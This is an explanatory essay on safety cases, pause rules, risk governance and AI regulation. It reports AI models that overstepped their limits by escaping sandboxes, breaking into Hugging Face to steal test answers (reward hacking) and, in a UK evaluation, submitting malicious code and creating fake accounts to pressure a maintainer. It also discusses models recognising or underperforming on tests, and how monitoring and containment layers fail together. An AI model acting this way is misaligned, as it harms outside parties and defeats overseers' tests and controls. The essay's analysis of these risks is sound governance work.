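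OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the idea of safety cases to models that are still being trained. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that the rigour of aviation and nuclear power will be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. For now, its proposal would let developers continue training with documentation that falls short of a full safety case.

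### Five claims at 99%

Suppose a safety case needs five claims to be true together, and its writers are 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

With 20 such claims, it would be 82%. To be 99.99% sure of all five, the writers would have to be about 99.998% sure of each one, which is far more confidence than anyone can honestly claim about an AI model's intentions.

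Dependence between the claims helps, unlike dependence between backup pumps. If the writers are 99% sure of each of the five claims, they could be 99% sure of the whole argument if the claims can only be false together, and at worst 95% sure if no two can be false together. If a claim is false, the argument no longer rules out a disaster, but a disaster won't necessarily follow.

When a developer offers several reasons for the same claim, a shared error weakens more than one of them. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Two are its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests of the current ones. If models can hide misalignment from tests, both reasons are weaker.

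### Will the model try?

The argument that a model won't try to cause harm looked weak for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model had internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

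A later version, Mythos 5.2, seems less prone to escape from sandboxes. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic found this in controlled tests.

A model's lower tendency to escape doesn't show that its sandbox is any stronger. It also doesn't establish how often the model would escape in ordinary use, which may offer more or fewer ways out than a test. Even a low escape rate would matter for a model that does many tasks. A hypothetical model that escaped in 3% of tasks would have about a 95% chance of escaping at least once in 100 independent tasks.

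The improvement could come from better training or, at least in part, from the model getting better at recognising tests, since Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that test awareness might be more common than it believed. The sandbox results are therefore good evidence that the model behaves better in tests, but weaker evidence that it does so elsewhere.

### Objections to safety cases

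Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose theory of accidents underlies STPA, raised a general objection to safety cases long before companies wrote them for AI. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what you already believe.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that the people responsible for the safety case had missed the fire hazard. They had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. To prevent this, Leveson proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

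Supporters of safety cases have mostly taken this as advice on how to write them. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a separate team write a "risk case", arguing that the danger is unacceptable, so that whoever decides hears both sides. That would help if the second team had the same access to the model as the first and would lose nothing if its argument prevailed. OpenAI has made a start on access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

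Confirmation bias isn't unique to safety cases. WASH-1400 presented a risk model rather than a safety case, and its reviewers still found it overconfident.

Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases can't replace risk models. A safety case doesn't aim to map every route from a hazard to a harm, or to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. A developer could argue flawlessly that its model won't help criminals attack hospitals without having considered water treatment plants. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

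A safety case can contain a risk model. British nuclear operators, for instance, include probabilistic risk assessments in theirs. A safety case can also use evidence that nobody knows how to turn into a probability, which includes most of the evidence about loss of control. This doesn't really contradict Touzet and colleagues, who object to using a safety case instead of a risk model.

Researchers disagree about who should judge safety. Touzet and colleagues point out that researchers working on AI safety cases often assume the industry should argue for its own safety. They outline an alternative in which regulators require developers to model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance.

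### Do the layers fail together?

No measure described so far is good enough to rely on alone, so companies combine them. OpenAI's approach, which it calls defence in depth, has four layers: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. Like a reactor's backup pumps, the layers add much less protection if they fail together.

Safety layers that rely on AI may miss the same things. In the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring, detectors inspect the internal activity of the model they are guarding, and automated investigators then take over. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were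 wrong. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used ordinary test questions, so it doesn't measure how often a model and its monitor would overlook the same attack, but it makes independent errors a poor default assumption.

If AI developers followed the FAA's rule on proving independence, they would treat a model's refusals, a filter trained on similar data and a monitor from the same model family as one layer until someone showed that they fail independently. Developers could test this by measuring how often the monitor catches attacks that got past the filter, instead of reporting a separate score for each.

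Layers of protection that work in different ways are probably more reliable than similar ones. Ziosi and colleagues group mitigations by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider ecosystem. A disconnected network cable, for example, doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so a flaw in the model can't directly disable this protection. But people still have to leave the cable disconnected, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that they can get this wrong.

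### What can anyone guarantee?

Touzet and colleagues want developers to prove that the worst harms from AI can't happen, but such a proof would require a blueprint of the model, and nobody has one for today's models. They therefore call for research into new kinds of AI whose safety people could verify.

Developers of present models can get firmer guarantees about a model's surroundings. One of the measures RAND recommends is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and the only way out carries 100,000 bytes a second. Copying them would take:

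10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Neither a thief nor a model can speed up that connection by being clever. An attacker could still compress the file or carry out a disk, so the guarantee covers only one route. It also depends on the hardware, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

The same limit doesn't stop dangerous answers. Five pages of instructions for a weapon are perhaps 10,000 bytes and would take a tenth of a second to send. Cutting the connection completely would stop them, but then nobody outside could use the model. A developer that lets people ask questions and read the replies has to rely on filters, monitors and training to control what the replies contain. It can test these measures but can't prove that they will always work.

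## When should each step happen, and when should work stop?

No test can prove that safeguards will always work, so a developer has to keep testing them as the model improves and more people use it. Campos and colleagues divide this work into planning, training and the period after release. OpenAI also treats use by its own staff as a separate stage between training and release.

### One model from plan to release

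Suppose a company starts planning a model in January and hopes to release it in the autumn. During planning, its staff review the known risks, work out how each could lead to harm, set a limit on risk and choose the paired thresholds for risks and safeguards. They also start building the safeguards they expect to need.

The main training run begins in April. Staff test the model at regular intervals and check that the safeguards still meet their own thresholds. Red teamers now have the model to probe, so they can look for dangers nobody has listed. If they find one, the company revises its risk models and thresholds.

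In July, employees start using the model for ordinary work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before this step and again before release. One of its tests replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. The same filters against cyber and biological misuse apply to employees and customers.

Before the autumn release, the company tests the model more widely and reviews any alerts from the months of internal use. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers.

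After release, the company can count incidents in its usage records. These counts are a closer measure of actual harm than a score on hacking puzzles. Campos and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for them too, in case the earlier risk models were too optimistic. For example, if criminals used the model in more than a certain number of attacks, the company would have to add safeguards.

### A risk register

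Campos and colleagues want the company to record all this in a risk register, a continuously updated list that any employee can consult. An entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use one of the company's models to shut down a hospital |
| Owner | The head of cybersecurity products |
| Limit | 1% a year |
| Risk before safeguards | 8% a year |
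| Risk after safeguards | 0.8% a year |
| Risk indicator | Share of hacking tasks solved: 45% now, threshold 60% |
| Control indicator | Share of determined attackers who beat the safeguards: 10% now |
| Link between the two | At 60%, the risk before safeguards would be 20% a year, so at most 5% of attackers may succeed |
| Action plan | Finish a new filter by February; have outsiders attack it in March; start the training run only if at most 5% succeed |

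Today's safeguards are good enough for today's model, but if the next model reaches 60% and the safeguards stay the same, the remaining risk will be 20% × 10%, or 2% a year, twice the limit. The entry gives the company several months' warning.

The two risk levels refer to the company's riskiest model, which may be one that customers have never seen.

### The case for starting early

Campos and colleagues argue that developers should do most of this work before the final training run. Some safeguards, such as strong protection for the weights, take a long time to build. A company that leaves them until close to release will also face commercial pressure to accept weaker ones. If the thresholds and safeguards are ready in advance, the company mainly has to measure the model and search for new dangers once training starts, so safety work causes less delay.

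Before a model exists, it is hard to know which safeguards it will need. Campos and colleagues propose predicting this with scaling laws, which are statistical patterns relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Suppose a company trains three models, each with ten times as much computing power as the last, and they solve 15%, 30% and 45% of the hacking tasks. If the pattern holds, the next tenfold increase will bring the score to 60%, and the company knows it will need the stronger filter.

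Real scores are less orderly. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks based on real software flaws. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of them and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Scaling laws work best for a series of models trained in the same way, so this isn't a fair test of them. But companies often change their training methods, so they have the same difficulty predicting scores.

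OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the argument for starting early, but it also shows that writing down a threshold early doesn't help much unless the developer also builds the safeguards early. Most of the company's framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so OpenAI had known for years that extreme hacking ability would require extra safeguards. When it found in August 2026 that Astra might have that ability, many of its research systems still didn't meet the security standard it wanted, and it had to pause work while it upgraded them.

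Scaling laws are even less useful for predicting how a model will use its capabilities. A company might forecast that its next model will be good at hacking without foreseeing that the model will hack to cheat on a test. Campos and colleagues accept that forecasts can't replace measurements, and they keep open-ended red teaming in the training stage to catch such surprises. Companies can therefore use forecasts to start building safeguards early, but they should still run every test.

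### Harm before release

Engineers can finish an aircraft's safety assessment before anyone flies in it, because an aircraft can't crash while it is only a design. But an AI model may be running programs and using tools during training, long before the company has finished its safety work.

Besides unfinished safety training, 日本時事新聞 gives two reasons why OpenAI keeps strict controls at the research stage. Researchers sometimes use the models on a larger scale than customers do, and in one case had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

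In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards turned off. According to Willison, a model broke out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers instead of solving it. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model.

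The intrusion compromised some of Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that the model was one of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

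OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately to decide what could safely resume. The security firm CrowdStrike helped investigate, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports.

The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a company that assessed risk only before a release would never have assessed it.

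The second case, also in July, happened during a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) says that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the internet and may have behaved deceptively. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

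The institute published its report in early August. According to Yicai, the institute said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear without specific prompting.

Unlike OpenAI's model, Mythos 5 didn't have to escape, because the institute had given it internet access. The test itself put outsiders at risk, and a developer's own containment offers little protection when somebody else runs the test. Companies and outside testers should therefore assess the risks of a dangerous test before running it, as they would with a release.

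In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes laws that would require earlier risk assessments, each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally (Amodei, 2026).

### The rule for stopping

Campos and colleagues say that if a model has crossed a risk threshold, development must pause until its safeguards meet the matching control threshold. In the register above, the company couldn't continue developing a model that scored 60% while 10% of attackers still beat its safeguards.

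The rule doesn't specify how much work has to stop. A company that halts everything also halts the experiments that could show whether a new safeguard works, but one that halts only the most dangerous experiments may keep making its models more capable in the meantime.

OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced its first pause for safety reasons, citing the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra.

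OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold for longer, until smaller runs and further tests gave more evidence that the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. Many experiments involving Astra or hacking also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety research first, which was sensible because halting everything also halts safety work.

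The second pause began after a research model got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. Halting the work took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, which may explain part of the delay. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

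OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It blocked the escape route in two independent layers and resumed on 1 October. But it abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. The old run had already penalised the model for this kind of escape, but not enough to prevent it.

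During the pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic had seemed less inclined to stop. In February it had softened its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

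On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment, because it had decided that neither was yet good enough for its next generation of models. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Other research continued.

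OpenAI's August pause is the closest to the rule Campos and colleagues propose, because it followed evidence that a model might have crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The September pause came after a safeguard failed. Anthropic acted before the new model existed, which is when Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of their safety work.

None of the companies' stated conditions for resuming included a measurable threshold that outsiders could check. 刘 reports that people online asked what evidence they would ever see that OpenAI had met its own requirements. Some suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The September condition was somewhat easier to assess, because the fault was specific and OpenAI could test whether it had fixed it.

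OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. This may well be necessary, because its models had reached thresholds that had once been hypothetical. But a company isn't firmly bound by a stopping rule if it can rewrite the rule just when following it becomes burdensome.

### How much time does a delay buy?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that this is partly because the company's research and development hasn't stopped. (The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.)

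Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of events that haven't happened, so the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the figures.

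Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can use up much of a company's lead without doing much to slow the arrival of dangerous AI, so his view is consistent with the forecast. The delay was also meant to give Anthropic time for security and alignment work, and the figure of two or three days doesn't measure how much that work will achieve.

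The larger disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

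Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what should trigger a stop. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, a rule similar to that of Campos and colleagues. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and warns that decisions to block particular models will be contested while the science of risk assessment is immature. Such a limit would avoid some of those disputes, but it would also hold back work that poses little danger.

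### Checks shared between laboratories

A company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful rival. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed that the leading developers adopt common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could change as people become more capable and confidence in safety grows. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

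To help compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 10% every time, its perplexity is 10. If it gives the correct word 20%, its perplexity is 5, so a lower number is better. In general, for *n* words whose correct probabilities are *p₁* to *pₙ*:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks. Developers' scores would also be comparable only if they used the same text and counted words the same way. However, OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity.

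OpenAI wants the first check to be whether people can monitor the model well enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

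Somebody has to propose a common threshold before companies can agree on one. But companies can't use the proposal to stop a training run until they name a figure for the threshold. They would also have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause.

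## Who is accountable for the risk?

A stopping rule is useful only if someone is responsible for applying it. Campos and colleagues divide responsibility inside an AI company into six functions: decisions, advice and challenge, culture, oversight, audit, and transparency. Oversight and audit must be independent of the managers who make the decisions.

### One release decision

Suppose the company with the risk register wants to release its new model next week. The model solves 60% of the hacking tasks, so at most 5% of determined attackers can be allowed to get past its safeguards. In the final test, 7% get past them. The remaining risk of a hospital shutdown is 20% × 7%, or 1.4% a year, which is over the 1% limit.

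The head of cybersecurity products is the risk owner, the named manager responsible for keeping this risk within its limit. The risk owner takes the result to a committee of senior managers, which has a rule against releasing a model that exceeds a limit. It helps that the rule was written months earlier, because by now a launch date and perhaps some bonuses depend on the committee's decision.

The risk owner argues that the testers were more skilled than real criminals, so the true figure is probably under 5%. This could be right, but the chief risk officer's job is to challenge it. The chief risk officer is a senior executive who runs the risk management process but doesn't own any of the risks. They might ask whether anyone has evidence about real criminals' skill, and whether the risk owner would have questioned the test if the result had been 4%. A central risk team supports the chief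 risk officer, tracks the risks and prepares information for the committee and the board.

A junior tester may know something the committee doesn't, for example that the filter fails more often in long conversations, which the test left out. Culture affects whether the committee hears about it. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have an incentive to report good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. If each of four levels passes on 70% of the bad news it hears, only 24% (0.7⁴) reaches the top.

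If the committee wants to release the model anyway, the board of directors can object. Directors are supposed to take a longer view than managers, whose performance is judged over months. The boards of most listed companies have an audit committee, and those of banks often have a separate risk committee. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that helps choose directors.

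A board's formal powers may be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board that wanted to stop a popular release could face similar pressure, although this dispute wasn't about a measured risk.

Auditors check whether the process worked, for instance whether staff ran the test as described and whether the committee followed its own rule. They don't make the release decision. Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee, so the managers they investigate can't easily silence them. Companies also hire outside auditors for technical subjects that their own auditors don't understand.

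Finally, the company tells outsiders about its risks, its governance and any serious incidents. Listed companies already disclose risks to their own business. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to disclose risks to society too, including risks to the hospital's patients.

### Why the adviser should not own the risk

If the head of cybersecurity products were also the chief risk officer, the same person would have to argue for a release and look for flaws in that argument. Campos and colleagues separate the two roles because a manager under pressure to meet a deadline is likely to sacrifice safety.

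Making the chief risk officer own every risk is the opposite mistake. Product managers would then have less reason to worry about the hazards they create, and the chief risk officer would have past decisions to defend.

Giving the risk owner and the adviser separate jobs isn't enough if the owner controls the adviser's pay and promotion. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. An investigation for the bank's independent directors, published in 2017, found that the risk officer for the branch network answered mainly to the executive who ran it. The central risk department had little power to intervene.

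*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis of 2007–08 if their chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. But banks chose their own reporting lines, so the better results may be due to cautious boards that chose both an independent risk officer and safer loans.

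### Three lines of defence

Many industries organise these roles into three lines of defence. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how AI companies could do the same:

| Line | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Manage the risks that their own work creates |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Advise the first line and challenge its decisions |
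| Third | Internal auditors | Check the other two and report to the board |

Schuett argues that the model could reveal gaps, such as a risk left unmanaged because two teams each think the other is handling it. It would also give the board a source of information other than senior management.

The best evidence for strong risk departments comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 large American banks on features such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

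Evidence against the three lines model also comes from banks. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. JPMorgan Chase had all three lines in early 2012, when one of its trading offices exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months, according to a US Senate investigation. The office's trades lost the bank over $6 billion.

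These findings are compatible. The studies suggest that a powerful risk officer helps, but they don't test the three-line structure itself, and a company can have all three lines on paper without giving anyone in the second the power to refuse. At an AI company, the three lines could also fail together. If they all rely on the same capability test and the model held back during it, all three will approve the release.

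Britain responded to the banking failures by making individuals answerable. Since 2016, large banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each area of the business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area. A risk owner at an AI company has a similar job description but answers mainly to the employer, which may have wanted the model released.

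### Protecting people who report problems

Aviation has separate protections for people who report their own mistakes and people who report their employer.

The NASA system described earlier removes names from reports of mistakes and usually spares the reporter a penalty. European law goes further and forbids airlines from punishing staff for errors they report, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Under this approach, known as "just culture", a pilot can safely report mishearing an instruction but is not protected for flying drunk.

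American aviation workers who report their employer's safety violations can complain to the Department of Labor if the employer retaliates. The department can order the employer to reinstate them and pay their lost wages. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

AI workers have little of the first kind of protection and some of the second. An engineer who mistakenly leaves a test connected to the internet has no body like NASA to report it to. If harmless mistakes like this were reported, all the other AI companies could learn from them, as TWA could have learned from the United crew's near miss.

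Whistleblowing has become easier since 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. California's SB 53 now forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep the people who use it informed.

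California's whistleblower protection is narrower than aviation's. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect a red teamer but probably not a salesperson who saw the same test results. It also excludes contractors. But employees don't always have to show that the company broke a rule. A specific and substantial danger can be enough, which is important because the industry has so few rules.

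In October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but their information soon goes out of date.

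### What the law requires

The EU has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale attacks and loss of control. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes how to do this. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act.

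The chapter resembles the framework of Campos and colleagues in several ways. Signatories decide in advance which risks they will accept, explain why, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and assurance, much like the three lines of defence.

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

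Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws based mainly on disclosure. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York has opened registration under its law, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the terms. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

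| Law | Main duties | In force | Deadlines and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report to the AI Office on each model | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
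| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | 1 January 2027 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states, plus independent audits | Start of 2027 | First annual audits in 2028 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The maximum Californian fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, which is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model. Bad publicity and lawsuits might influence the company more.

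California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the developer's promises more binding, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A commitment to "appropriate safeguards", for example, is much harder to break than a commitment to stop at a 1% risk. The developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and explains why.

The Illinois audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but their value will depend on what the auditors check. An accountant compares a company's books with standards the company didn't write. An auditor who checks an AI company only against its own framework could give a clean report to a company with a weak one.

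Auditors can also lose their independence when they are paid by the companies they audit. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect auditors. No such body inspects AI auditors, and the few organisations with enough expertise to audit AI may need the companies' goodwill to get access to models.

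### What an aviation or nuclear regulator can do

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. The regulator can ground the aircraft later, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX for 20 months. In the US, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at the plant.

A nuclear regulator can act on bad management before anyone gets hurt. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room.

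| Power | FAA or NRC | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a numerical limit or goal for risk | Yes | No | No |
| Can examine the product itself | Yes | Yes | No general power |
| Must approve it before use | Yes | No | No |
| Can order it out of use | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU comes closest to the oversight used in aviation and nuclear power. The Commission can evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order the company to withdraw it. But withdrawal comes after release, and the company can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

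A licence to release a model would also not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during internal testing. To cover cases like that, an AI regulator would need authority over training and internal use, much as the NRC oversees a reactor from construction onwards.

A regulator can have all these powers and still lack independence. The FAA had them when it let Boeing's employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. The NRC is now rewriting its rules under an executive order from President Trump, who also wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, reports that one proposal would reduce reporting of non-emergency events and change the requirements on earthquake risk. The NRC says it can do this without compromising public safety. Some of its old rules may well be unnecessary,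 but a deadline tied to a growth target puts the NRC under the kind of pressure that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Ten gaps in Britain

The UK has one of the world's leading government bodies for testing AI but no law specifically for frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps:

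1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, internal use and containment are insufficient.
5. Companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
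8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models.
9. Victims lack adequate ways to get compensation.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The AI Security Institute, which found the troubling behaviour of Mythos 5 in July, fills some of these gaps informally. But it isn't a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that nobody has to act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

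The MPs want the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. They recommend combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The convention matters because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Britain could block these models from its own market, but it has little power over how a company in California trains them.

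### Hazard levels and resident examiners

An unsigned American proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows directly from nuclear power. It calls for a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government scientists, security agencies and health agencies would set the levels within six months and test them against real incidents.

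The model is the US Department of Energy's classification of nuclear facilities. An accident could seriously affect people beyond the site at a category 1 facility, people across the site at category 2, and only people near the accident at category 3. Officials assign most facilities to a category largely by the amount and type of radioactive material they hold.

Nobody can measure an AI model's hacking ability directly, so officials would have to rely on capability tests. These can become too easy for newer models, and models can recognise when they are being tested. Even so, a common scale would immediately fix an inconsistency between companies. At present, the same hacking ability could require extra safeguards under OpenAI's framework but not under Anthropic's.

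The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a company was still building a model. The Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories, and bank regulators do something similar. The examiners would deal only with national security and would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

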